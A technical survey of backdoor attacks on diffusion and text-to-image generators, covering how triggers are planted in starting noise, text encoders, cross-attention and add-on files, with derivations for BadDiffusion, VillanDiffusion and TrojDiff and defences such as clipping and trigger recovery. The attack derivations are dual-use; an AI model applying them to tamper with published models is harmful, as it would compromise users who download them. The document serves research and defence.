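# Backdoors in diffusion and text-to-image generative models

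## How diffusion image generators work and where a backdoor can enter

A backdoor in an image generator is a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into the model. The generator works as users expect on ordinary input, but when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it produces something the attacker chose beforehand, called the target, such as a fixed picture or a different object from the one in the prompt. Research on such backdoors in diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, goes back to 2022. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, put a backdoor into the network that removes noise, and Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, put one into the component that processes the prompt. Where a trigger can sit and what it takes to plant one depend on how the generator is built, so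 this section covers that first.

### From image to noise and back

Training a diffusion model starts with real images and ruins them by degrees. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM), gave the method the form on which most later work builds. Their forward process takes an image $x_0$ and adds a little Gaussian noise, random values from a bell curve, in each of $T = 1000$ steps. Step $t$ shrinks the current image by a factor $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$ and adds noise of variance $\beta_t$, which rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over the run. Sums of Gaussians are again Gaussian, so nobody has to carry out the steps one at a time. With $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to step $t$, a single draw of noise gives the image at any step:

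$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

On this schedule, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ is about 0.006, so $x_T$ contains less than one percent of the original signal and is effectively pure noise.

The denoiser, $\epsilon_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for its weights), takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and has to output the noise that went in. Training picks an image, a step and a noise sample at random and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error:

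$$L = \mathbb E_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2\,\right]$$

Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a bound on the likelihood of the data and then dropped the bound's weighting factors, because the pictures came out better without them. A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the finished image, since solving the forward equation for $x_0$ gives

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}$$

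The training loss is a regression on pairs of noisy inputs and correct answers, and no part of it specifies what an image should show. Whoever supplies the pairs, or changes the rule that makes them, therefore determines which images the denoiser learns to produce. Chou and colleagues changed the rule so that, for some training examples, the forward process runs from the target image to noise with a trigger mixed in.

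To make a new image, a sampler draws a random $x_T$ and calls the denoiser over and over. The "ancestral" sampler of Ho and colleagues computes

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - \beta_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\,/\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

where $z$ is a fresh draw of noise at every step except the last. This sampler is stochastic, and the same $x_T$ can end in very different images.

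Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (DDIM), noticed that the training loss depends only on how each $x_t$ relates to $x_0$. How one step relates to the next plays no part in it. A single trained denoiser therefore serves a whole family of samplers, with no retraining:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z$$

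The sampler guesses the finished image, moves part of the way back towards the current noisy one, and adds fresh noise of size $\sigma_t$. (The DDIM paper writes $\alpha_t$ for the quantity that is $\bar\alpha_t$ here.) A setting called $\eta$ scales the fresh noise:

$$\sigma_t^2 = \eta^2\,\beta_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})\,/\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)$$

The formula reduces to the DDPM sampler at $\eta = 1$. At $\eta = 0$ it adds no fresh noise, so the image depends only on $x_T$. This deterministic version also loses much less quality when steps are skipped. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, Song and colleagues measured an FID (a distance from real images, lower is better) of 13.36 with ten steps at $\eta = 0$ and 41.07 at $\eta = 1$. With all thousand steps, the two were close, at 4.04 and 4.73.

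Deterministic DDIM sampling amounts to solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE) with Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) derives a closely related equation, the probability flow ODE, which can be solved with any numerical ODE solver. Many fast samplers are such solvers.

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise is the only random input. The thousand-step ancestral sampler draws noise 999 more times after the start, so a noise-trigger attack designed for one kind of sampler may not work with the other.

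### One prompt, from text to picture

Running the denoiser on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained one network to compress an image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and another to restore the image from it. Diffusion then runs on the latents, written $z_t$. With eightfold compression on each side, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. Stable Diffusion uses this design.

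In Stable Diffusion, as Struppek and colleagues describe it, a tokenizer puts the prompt in lower case, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pads the list to a fixed length. The text encoder then turns each token into a vector. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, this encoder is the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. The rest of the system receives the prompt only as these vectors, so if the encoder is given "a boat on a lake" but returns the vectors for another sentence, the generator will draw what that other sentence describes.

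Meanwhile the sampler draws a random latent $z_T$. At each step the denoiser processes the current latent, and several of its layers bring in the prompt by cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's intermediate representation of the image, $\tau(y)$ is the set of prompt vectors, $d$ is the length of a key, and the three $W$'s are learned matrices. Each position in the image has a query, and each token has a key and a value. The better a position's query matches a token's key, the more that token's value contributes to that position. *A-STAR* (2023) shows these matches as attention maps, which for a prompt with a cat and a bird highlight the parts of the image where the cat and the bird are. After the last step, the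 image decoder turns $z_0$ into pixels.

The prompt affects the image only through the keys $K = W_K\tau(y)$ and values $V = W_V\tau(y)$, so an attacker tries to change these. One attacker alters the text encoder $\tau$, so that a trigger is encoded as the vectors of a different text. Another alters the denoiser's matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, so that the trigger's ordinary vectors yield different keys and values. The image may be the same in both cases, but the tampering is in different files, so a defender has to look for it in different places.

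### What has changed since Stable Diffusion 1.5

Most backdoor experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 or closely related models. Their denoiser is a U-Net, a convolutional network with cross-attention layers that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again. Newer models have moved to transformers. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes MM-DiT, the transformer design behind Stable Diffusion 3. It cuts the latent into two-by-two patches, puts the patch vectors and text vectors into one sequence, and applies attention across the whole sequence, with separate weights for text and image. Information flows both ways, so the text vectors change from layer to layer, whereas a U-Net's cross-attention layers all use the same fixed output of the text encoder. MM-DiT also receives a pooled summary of the prompt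 separately, together with the time step. In a comparison on the same data, it did better than a transformer with cross-attention.

Rectified flow also takes a different path from image to noise. It still mixes the two, but with coefficients that give a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network predicts the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$ along it. Sampling means solving an ODE, so it is deterministic unless someone deliberately adds noise.

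Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in October 2024, keeps the MM-DiT. Campus Technology's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion 3.5 Text-to-Image Generation Model* (2024) gives 8.1 billion parameters for the large version and 2.5 billion for the medium one. A distilled variant needs only four steps. The model card, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, lists three fixed, pretrained text encoders, where version 1.5 had one. *ConceptAttention* (2025) reports that Flux, a rival open model, has the same basic design, and *DiTailed* (2026) describes large rectified-flow models as the basis of recent work on images and video.

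The older attacks may not carry over unchanged. Some edit cross-attention matrices, which have no exact counterpart in an MM-DiT, and a tampered text encoder in Stable Diffusion 3.5 works alongside two clean ones. Fine-tuning the whole denoiser on poisoned examples seems less tied to one architecture, but this also needs to be tested.

### What counts as a backdoor

Chou and colleagues set two conditions for a backdoor. Utility requires the backdoored model to perform about as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent. Specificity requires the target to appear reliably and exactly when the trigger is present. Specificity alone is not enough, because users would soon abandon a generator that produced the attacker's image every time.

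A backdoor's target can be a whole picture or a single attribute of one. Struppek and colleagues distinguish backdoors that replace the entire prompt with a hidden one from backdoors that change only one attribute, such as the style, and leave the rest of the scene alone. The payload, which is separate from the target, is what the attacker uses the target for, such as unsafe content, bias or advertising.

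Backdoors can be confused with data poisoning and adversarial prompts. Data poisoning means tampering with training data. It is one way to create a backdoor, but an attacker can also create one by changing the training loss or editing the model's weights directly, and some poisoning damages a model without installing a trigger. Adversarial prompts are inputs crafted to get forbidden output from a model whose weights have not been tampered with. Truong, Dang and Le (2024) therefore treat them as a separate class of attack in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*.

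### Who is in a position to plant one

Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, trace backdoors in diffusion systems to poisoned datasets and already compromised third-party models. Small add-on files should count as a separate, third entry point.

The most powerful attacker trains or alters the weights and publishes them. In Chou and colleagues' scenario, the attacker may change the training data, the loss and every other setting, or fine-tune somebody else's clean model. The user downloads the result, generates some images, computes the FID and accepts the model if the score is as good as advertised. This check measures utility, which a competent backdoor leaves intact. Struppek and colleagues instead assume an attacker who alters only the text encoder and spreads it through a look-alike web address or a malicious code repository, without knowing the victim's other components.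 Planting one backdoor took them less than two minutes. Applications usually use such encoders without further training, so the backdoor does not have to survive fine-tuning.

An attacker can also publish only an add-on to a model. Personalization methods teach a generator a new subject or style from a few images, and the result can be a small file containing one new word vector (textual inversion) or a set of changes to the weights (LoRA). Users load these files on top of a base model they already trust, and inspecting that model won't reveal the backdoor because it is in the add-on. Open releases encourage this kind of sharing. For example, Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* advertises the models as highly customizable and offers them for download.

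The weakest attacker can only put images and captions where others will collect them. Truong and colleagues point out that large diffusion models learn from data from many open sources, which makes this attack possible. But this attacker chooses neither the loss nor the poison rate (the share of altered examples in the final training set), and the developer's routine data preparation can interfere. Esser and colleagues filtered out sexual content, images with low aesthetic scores and near-duplicates, and trained on an equal mix of original and machine-written captions. These steps weren't meant to stop backdoors, but a trigger word that exists only in the original captions would presumably drop out of about half of the examples. They also kept their text encoders frozen during training, so poisoned pairs could have affected the denoiser but nothing before it.

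Once a backdoor is planted, its trigger still has to get into the input. The attacker may type a text trigger, or may choose a phrase that innocent users will type anyway. Struppek and colleagues also suggest a malicious prompt-improvement tool that inserts the trigger. A noise trigger is harder to deliver because someone has to control the starting noise, which the software normally generates without any input from the person typing the prompt.

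### Measures and entry points

A few measures recur throughout the literature:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared pixel difference between the output and the target, and makes sense only when the target is one fixed picture.
- Fréchet inception distance (FID) runs a set of generated images and a set of real ones through an image-recognition network, fits a Gaussian to each set of features and takes the distance between the two.
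- The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for a text, and so indicates how well a picture fits a prompt.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs whose output a classifier or a human judge counts as showing the target.
- Preservation rate (PSR) is the share of the prompt's other content that still appears when the trigger is present.

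The table sets the five main entry points against the access that each requires.

| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Access needed to plant it | Where the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | The denoiser's weights, through an altered forward process | Control of training or fine-tuning, and a victim who loads the weights | In $x_T$, so someone must control the noise |
| Text encoder | The encoder's weights | A copy of the clean encoder and some text; no access to the denoiser | In the prompt |
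| Cross-attention | The denoiser's key and value matrices | A copy of the denoiser, and a victim who loads the altered one | In the prompt |
| Small fine-tune | A word vector or a compact weight correction | A public base model and a few images; the victim must load the file | In the prompt |
| Training data | Images and captions | A place where developers collect data; no access to the model | Usually in the prompt |

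## Triggers hidden in the starting noise

The earliest backdoors in the denoiser itself used a noise trigger. The attacker picks a pattern, such as a grey square or a small stop sign, and adds it to the random noise that sampling starts from. Chou and colleagues tested their version of this attack, BadDiffusion, on models that take no prompt, so the starting noise was the only input an attacker could tamper with.

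A pattern buried in noise may be hard for a person to see, but a network can learn to detect it because the pattern stays the same while the noise varies from sample to sample. Suppose the trigger shifts each of $n$ pixel values by $s$ standard deviations of the noise. Multiplying the noise by the pattern, value by value, and adding up the products gives a score that is $s\sqrt n$ standard deviations higher when the pattern is present. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels in three colour channels covers 588 values, so a shift of only half a standard deviation raises the score by about 12 standard deviations. Clean noise will practically never score that high by chance. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels with the same shift raises the score by only about 3.5 standard deviations.

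### A second route from image to noise

BadDiffusion keeps ordinary training for most examples and sends the rest through a second forward process. For each of these, the attacker takes a clean image $x$ and stamps the trigger $g$ onto it with a mask $M$, which is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere:

$$r = M \odot g + (1-M)\odot x$$

The result $r$ is the trigger image. The target $y$ then takes the place of the real image, and $r$ enters the mixture as the target fades:

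$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

At $t = 0$ this is the target and nothing else. At $t = T$ almost nothing of the target remains, and $x'_T$ is ordinary noise centred on $r$ instead of on zero. Running the process backwards should therefore lead from noise with a trigger to the target. (A later equation in the BadDiffusion paper gives $r$ the weight $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, which doesn't fit the paper's own derivation. The weight above does.)

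To plant this backdoor, an attacker has to change the training program, because that program draws the noise and computes the correct answers. Adding images to the dataset is not enough. The poison rate in these experiments is therefore the share of examples that go through the second process, and an attacker who runs the training can set it to any value.

### The correction that an ordinary sampler needs

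The victim will use a standard sampler, which contains no reference to $r$. So the denoiser's output has to make up for the trigger at every step, and the size of the correction follows from a short calculation. Subtracting $r$ from both sides of the poisoned process gives

$$x'_t - r = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(y - r) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

This is an ordinary diffusion process that starts from the "image" $y - r$. The usual ancestral step reverses it correctly, if one applies the step to $x'_t - r$ and adds $r$ back afterwards:

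$$x'_{t-1} = \frac{x'_t - (1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r - \beta_t\,\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

The unaltered sampler takes the same step without the term in $r$, and with the denoiser's output in place of $\epsilon$. The two steps agree if the denoiser outputs $\epsilon + c_t r$ where it would normally output $\epsilon$, with $c_t$ chosen so that $\beta_t c_t/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t} = 1-\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. Since $\beta_t = 1-\alpha_t = (1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})(1+\sqrt{\alpha_t})$, this simplifies to

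$$c_t = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Each single step is small, so $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ is close to 1 and $c_t$ is about half of $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. On the thousand-step DDPM schedule, with $\beta_t$ rising evenly, the values are:

| Step $t$ | Weight of the target, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ | Weight of the trigger image, $1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ | Correction $c_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
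| 1000 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

In training, the correct output is $\epsilon$ for a clean example and $\epsilon + c_t r$ for a poisoned one. The denoiser must distinguish the two using the noisy input. Early in sampling, the trigger identifies a poisoned input, and by the time the trigger has faded, the partly formed target identifies it instead.

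In training, the region around the trigger contains part of a clean image, but Chou and colleagues activate the backdoor with noise centred on the trigger alone. Their results show that the backdoor still works despite this difference.

### What BadDiffusion achieved

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public DDPM, which Google had trained on CIFAR-10, for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. They used two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, and five targets: the trigger pattern, a shifted copy of it, a box in the corner, a shoe and a hat. They measured error as the MSE between output and target, averaged over 10,000 triggered samples. The ranges below cover all ten combinations of trigger and target.

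| Poison rate | Error (MSE) | FID without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (downloaded model) | 0.106 to 0.338 | 14.83 |
| 5% | 0.051 to 0.166 | 8.09 to 9.92 |
| 10% | 0.0026 to 0.0095 | 7.42 to 10.98 |
| 20% | 0.00001 to 0.0007 | 7.68 to 12.86 |
| 50% | under 0.00003 | 7.68 to 20.10 |
| 90% | under 0.00001 | 7.22 to 55.42 |

The paper calls a 5% poison rate sufficient in most settings, but the errors at that rate cast doubt on this. With the stop sign as trigger and the hat as target, the clean model's error is 0.241, and the model poisoned at 5% still has an error of 0.080. This average could come from blurry hats or from a mixture of perfect hats and complete misses. The structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, is 0.65, and both numbers are consistent with a backdoor that works about two times in three. At a 20% poison rate, the model reproduces the target almost exactly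 in every combination.

Training for longer can make up for a low poison rate. When Chou and colleagues trained a model from scratch for 400 epochs, with the grey box as trigger, a 5% poison rate reduced the error for the hat to 0.000003. However, that model had an FID of 18, compared with 8.5 for their fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning can also be too short. At a poison rate of 20%, with the grey box and the hat, the error was 0.084 after 10 epochs, 0.0071 after 20, 0.0006 after 30 and 0.00001 after 50. The appendix lists 10 epochs as enough for this combination, but the average similarity to the hat was only 0.61 at that point. Ten epochs were enough at a poison rate of 50%, where the error was 0.0007.

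Most of the backdoored models have a better FID than the clean one. Their 50 extra epochs of training on CIFAR-10 are a more likely cause than the backdoor. The right comparison is a model fine-tuned for equally long on clean data. Chou and colleagues report an FID of about 28.59 for that model and describe it as better than the original's 14.83, but lower is better, so either the number or the description must be wrong. The experiment shows that a user who checks the FID would accept the backdoored model, but it doesn't establish whether poisoning reduces quality.

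The choice of trigger matters at very high poison rates. With the stop sign, the FID stayed below 8 even at a 90% poison rate, whereas with the grey box trigger and the corner target it rose to 55. Chou and colleagues suspect that simple triggers make training collapse more easily. They also varied the trigger size, apparently at a 5% poison rate, since the errors at the standard size match those from the 5% runs. With the grey box trigger and the hat target, the error was 0.013 for an 18 by 18 pixel patch and 0.233 for a 4 by 4 patch, which is hardly better than having no backdoor. They found no such trend for the stop sign, but its errors were high at nearly every size.

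They also spent 100 epochs fine-tuning a model trained on 256 by 256 pixel faces from CelebA-HQ, with a pair of eyeglasses as the trigger and a picture of a cat as the target. At a poison rate of 20% the error fell from 0.385 to 0.003, and at 50% to 0.00002, while the FID improved slightly, from 8.43 to about 7.5. On the same model, a grey box trigger was harder to link to a hat target, with an error of 0.066 at 20% and 0.001 at 30%. Each result comes from a single run.

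### Why deterministic samplers break the backdoor

All these results come from the ancestral sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step. When Chou and colleagues switched to DDIM or to DPM-Solver, a fast ODE solver, the backdoor mostly disappeared. They attributed this to the different assumptions behind these samplers and guessed that a suitable correction term would restore the backdoor.

The correction follows from the same algebra as before. The poisoned process is still an ordinary diffusion process once $r$ is subtracted, so one can write down the correct deterministic step for $x'_t - r$, add $r$ back and compare the result with the unaltered step. If the denoiser outputs $\epsilon + d_t r$, the two agree when

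$$d_t = \frac{1-\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t} - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}$$

For small steps this is very nearly $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, twice the value of $c_t$. The factor of two arises because both samplers have to remove about the same amount of trigger per step, roughly $\tfrac12\beta_t r$, but scale the denoiser's output differently. The ancestral sampler multiplies the output by about $\beta_t/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The deterministic sampler multiplies it by half that, because it adds no fresh noise that it would then have to remove, so it needs a correction twice as large. At the halfway step, a BadDiffusion model supplies 0.48 where DDIM needs 0.96. Part of the trigger then stays in the image, and after a few such steps the image no longer resembles anything from the poisoned training.

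Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, worked this out in general form. They describe sampling by a differential equation with a randomness setting $\zeta$, which is 1 for stochastic samplers and 0 for deterministic ones. In the notation used here, the correct answer for a poisoned example becomes

$$\epsilon + \frac{2}{1+\zeta}\,c_t\,r$$

With $\zeta = 1$ this is BadDiffusion, and with $\zeta = 0$ the correction doubles. The sampler itself stays untouched in both cases.

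The two papers can be compared directly in one setting, which uses CIFAR-10, a 10% poison rate, and a stop sign as both trigger and target.

| Training | Sampler | Error (MSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Ancestral | 0.148 |
| BadDiffusion | Ancestral | 0.0095 |
| BadDiffusion | DDIM | 0.128 |
| BadDiffusion | DPM-Solver | 0.130 |
| VillanDiffusion, $\zeta = 0$ | DDIM | 0.025 |
| VillanDiffusion, $\zeta = 0$ | DPM-Solver | 0.0094 |

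VillanDiffusion was fine-tuned for 100 epochs and BadDiffusion for 50, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. But 50 epochs were enough for BadDiffusion with the ancestral sampler, so shorter training can't explain its failure with the other two samplers. With a box in the corner as the target, BadDiffusion under DDIM had an error of 0.114, slightly worse than a clean model's 0.106. VillanDiffusion gets close to an exact copy of the target at a poison rate of 20%. With UniPC, another fast solver, a stop sign trigger produced the hat target with an error of 0.000125, compared with 0.241 for a clean model.

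DDIM's setting $\eta$ allows a more direct test because it changes only the amount of fresh noise. The main text of the VillanDiffusion paper reports that BadDiffusion fails at $\eta = 1$ and works at $\eta = 0$. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts and almost certainly a mistake. According to the appendix, BadDiffusion works only with stochastic samplers. Its error grows as $\eta$ decreases, while the error of a VillanDiffusion model trained for deterministic samplers shrinks.

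One set of weights can't produce both $c_t$ and $2c_t$ for the same input, so an attacker has to guess which kind of sampler the victim will use before publishing the weights. In practice the guess may not be hard, since many fast samplers are deterministic.

The rectified-flow models behind newer generators would make this kind of backdoor easier still to plant. Their path is a straight line, so a poisoned version would be $z'_t = (1-t)\,y + t\,(r + \epsilon)$, and the velocity along it is $r + \epsilon - y$. A denoiser that learns this velocity needs no extra correction, because the sampler follows the velocity directly. The VillanDiffusion experiments predate these models, so this derivation is still untested.

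### Larger models need heavier poisoning

Chou and colleagues designed the VillanDiffusion loss to work with any schedule for mixing image and noise, which let them extend the attack beyond DDPM. The results on other models are weaker than those on CIFAR-10. On CelebA-HQ faces, they fine-tuned a DDPM for 1,500 epochs. A 20% poison rate was enough for a successful attack, but the FID rose by 25% to 85%. They think longer training would lower the FID.

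For a latent diffusion model trained on the same faces, they report that the attack succeeded with the stop sign and the hat at a poison rate of 70% after 2,000 epochs. With the eyeglasses and the cat, the FID rose by at most 7.2%, even at a poison rate of 90%.

Score-based models, an older kind of diffusion model, add increasingly large noise to the image without fading it. For these models, Chou and colleagues added training examples in which $r$ is the trigger with no picture around it, so that the backdoor would also respond to noise that contains no picture. When the number of added examples equaled 70% of the dataset's size, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time and the FID rose by 12.7%.

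An attacker who runs the training can use a poison rate of 70% or 90%. But judging by these numbers, a brief fine-tune may not always be enough, though it seemed to be on CIFAR-10. None of the noise-trigger experiments here involves a large text-to-image model. VillanDiffusion attacks Stable Diffusion, but with triggers in the captions.

### TrojDiff moves the correction into the sampler

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, developed a noise-trigger attack with a different division of labour. Their triggered noise comes from what they call a biased Gaussian:

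$$x_T = \mu + \gamma\,\epsilon, \qquad \mu = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the trigger and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise remains. The trigger can be a whole picture blended into the noise, such as Hello Kitty, or a small patch such as a white square in a corner. The forward process from a target image $x_0$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\gamma\,\epsilon + \mu)$$

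For these examples, the correct answer in training is still plain $\epsilon$. The denoiser learns to recognise the biased noise but never learns to take the trigger out, so the sampler has to do it. When it estimates the finished image, it must subtract the bias explicitly:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(\gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \mu\big)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The sampler must also scale any fresh noise by $\gamma$. A standard sampler does neither, so part of the trigger remains in its estimate of the image at every step. BadDiffusion builds the correction into the model's weights, so the victim's ordinary software applies it. A TrojDiff backdoor activates only if someone runs special sampling code that contains the trigger.

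Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who defines a new diffusion process, controls the training and designs the sampling procedure. They cite the danger of training data from open sources as motivation, but this attacker does far more than poison data. An unsuspecting user runs the normal sampler and gets normal pictures.

What TrojDiff adds is a wider choice of targets. BadDiffusion's target is one fixed picture. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

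- a class that the model already knows, so that triggered noise always gives, say, horses;
- a class from outside the training data;
- a single image, such as Mickey Mouse.

The first kind needs no images from outside the dataset. The training program uses each picture of the target class twice, once with clean noise and once with biased noise, so someone who inspected the dataset would find nothing wrong with it.

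Experiments with the attack used CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, with both DDPM and DDIM sampling. When the target was a class the model already knew, the attack success rate on CelebA reached 96.90%. It was above 98% for classes from outside the original dataset, and when the target was a single image, the error was around 0.0001. Three measures of image quality without the trigger hardly changed. The success rate for a known class is harder to interpret because the model also generates that class without the trigger. A model that drew CIFAR-10's ten classes equally often would produce the target class one time in ten.

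A backdoor that targets a whole class is probably more dangerous than one that targets a single image. A generator that keeps returning the same picture is obviously broken, but users might attribute a series of varied, plausible pictures from one class to chance.

### Triggers too faint to see

A stop sign or a cartoon character in the starting noise is visible to anyone who displays the noise as an image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Li, Ma and Cheng (2024) used an optimiser to find a trigger, a size-limited perturbation that steers the model to the target, and training in turn adapted the model to that perturbation. They applied the method to models with and without a prompt, and to inpainting and text-guided editing.

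The $s\sqrt n$ rule explains why a faint trigger can work. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the trigger shifts each one up or down by 0.1 standard deviations, nobody will notice, but a network that has learned the pattern gets a signal of 5.5 standard deviations.

A defender who doesn't know the pattern has a much harder time detecting the trigger. The obvious check is to measure the noise's overall strength by summing its squared values. For clean noise this sum averages 3,072 and typically varies by about 78. The faint trigger adds about 31, which is within the normal variation. So looking at the noise or running simple statistics on it offers little protection against a well-spread trigger. It is better to search the model's weights, as methods that reconstruct an unknown trigger do.

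### Who can alter a user's noise?

An obvious objection to these attacks is that the software normally draws the starting noise itself. The user may choose the seed, which initialises the random number generator, but can't use it to stamp a stop sign on the noise. A strong trigger won't appear by chance either, so if an attacker has only published the weights, the backdoor will probably never be activated.

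An attacker who controls the program that draws the noise wouldn't need a backdoor, because they could make the program display the target directly or load a different model. This objection applies especially to TrojDiff, which also requires the attacker's own sampling code.

Inpainting offers the best answer to how an attacker could get a trigger into the starting input. Chou and colleagues point out that when people use diffusion models to clean up noisy images or fill in missing parts, the starting input contains a picture from outside. The attacker only has to get the trigger into that picture. They tested this on CIFAR-10 using a model with a 10% poison rate and 2,048 images damaged by added noise, removed lines or a cut-out box. The model repaired images without the trigger, but produced the attacker's target image when the trigger, a stop sign, was present. Chou and colleagues got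 the same result with VillanDiffusion at a 20% poison rate, using four fast samplers.

The trigger image's design also helps the attack here, because a damaged photo with a stop sign on it looks much like the $r$ of the poisoned training examples, which has a real picture around the trigger. The experiments used only 32 by 32 pixel images with the trigger stamped on digitally, always in the same form. They don't show whether a real stop sign in a photograph, at another size or angle, would set off the backdoor.

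Hosted services are a less convincing case. The company that runs the model controls the noise and could feed triggered noise to selected customers, but it could just as easily swap the finished images. A backdoor would mainly help the company get past an auditor who reads the code and tests the model on clean noise, because the malicious behaviour is in the weights and the code only has to add a pattern to random numbers. If a service accepts starting noise from its callers, a customer could trigger a backdoor in a model that the company had downloaded in good faith. That customer would also be the one to receive the target, so real harm would require the output to reach someone else, for example through a public gallery or a training set. Chou and colleagues mention biased training sets as a possible use of backdoored generators.

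The objection doesn't apply when the person with the trigger has a legitimate reason to control the noise. Chou and colleagues note that a model's maker could plant a trigger as a hidden mark of ownership. A maker who suspects that a rival's model is a copy, and who obtains its weights, can start it from noise containing the trigger and see whether the target appears.

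## Finding and removing noise triggers

Someone who downloads a diffusion model usually doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor. In the BadDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues proposed the earliest defence, inference-time clipping, which doesn't require this knowledge. At each sampling step, it forces every value of the partly denoised image into the range from −1 to 1, where the pixel values of finished images lie. With the ancestral sampler, clipping disabled the backdoor and did little harm to clean images.

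About a third of the values in pure noise lie outside the clipping range, so the first clip reduces a small shift in the mean to about 68% of its size. Further clips presumably weaken the trigger until the denoiser no longer responds to it. Clipping also distorts clean noise, lowering its standard deviation from 1 to 0.72, but the ancestral sampler adds fresh noise at each of its hundreds of steps, so it can recover.

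Chou and colleagues later tried clipping against VillanDiffusion. With most deterministic samplers, clipping damaged the clean images without removing the backdoor. These samplers add no fresh noise to repair the distortion, and they take far fewer steps, so the trigger is clipped fewer times.

Chou and colleagues also tried adversarial neuron pruning, a defence developed for classifiers. It perturbs a network's neurons to increase its errors, looks for neurons that push the output towards the attacker's class, and removes them. On diffusion models, the outcome depended heavily on the learning rate of the search, and a defender who doesn't know the attacker's target has no good way to choose that rate.

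### The trace in the denoiser's output

A trigger pattern $r$ shifts the starting noise. This shift can't vanish after one step, because the next input would then look clean and the sampler would move toward an ordinary image. The correction $c_t r$ in a BadDiffusion denoiser's output is therefore a trace of the trigger.

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, used this to recover unknown triggers. Their method starts from a random pattern $\tau$ and adjusts it to minimise

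$$L(\tau) = \left\|\,\mathbb E_{\epsilon}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\big] - \lambda\tau\,\right\|$$

The loss is small when adding $\tau$ to the noise makes $\lambda\tau$ appear in the average output. It uses only step $T$, where the clean input is plain Gaussian noise, so the defender needs no images and doesn't have to run the sampler. An and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 on some of their models and kept 0.5, which gave the best detection and is also the value of $c_T$.

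Other attacks need a different $\lambda$, which is 0 for TrojDiff and about 1 for VillanDiffusion with deterministic samplers. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 probably wouldn't solve this, because a clean denoiser given almost pure noise should also return roughly its input.

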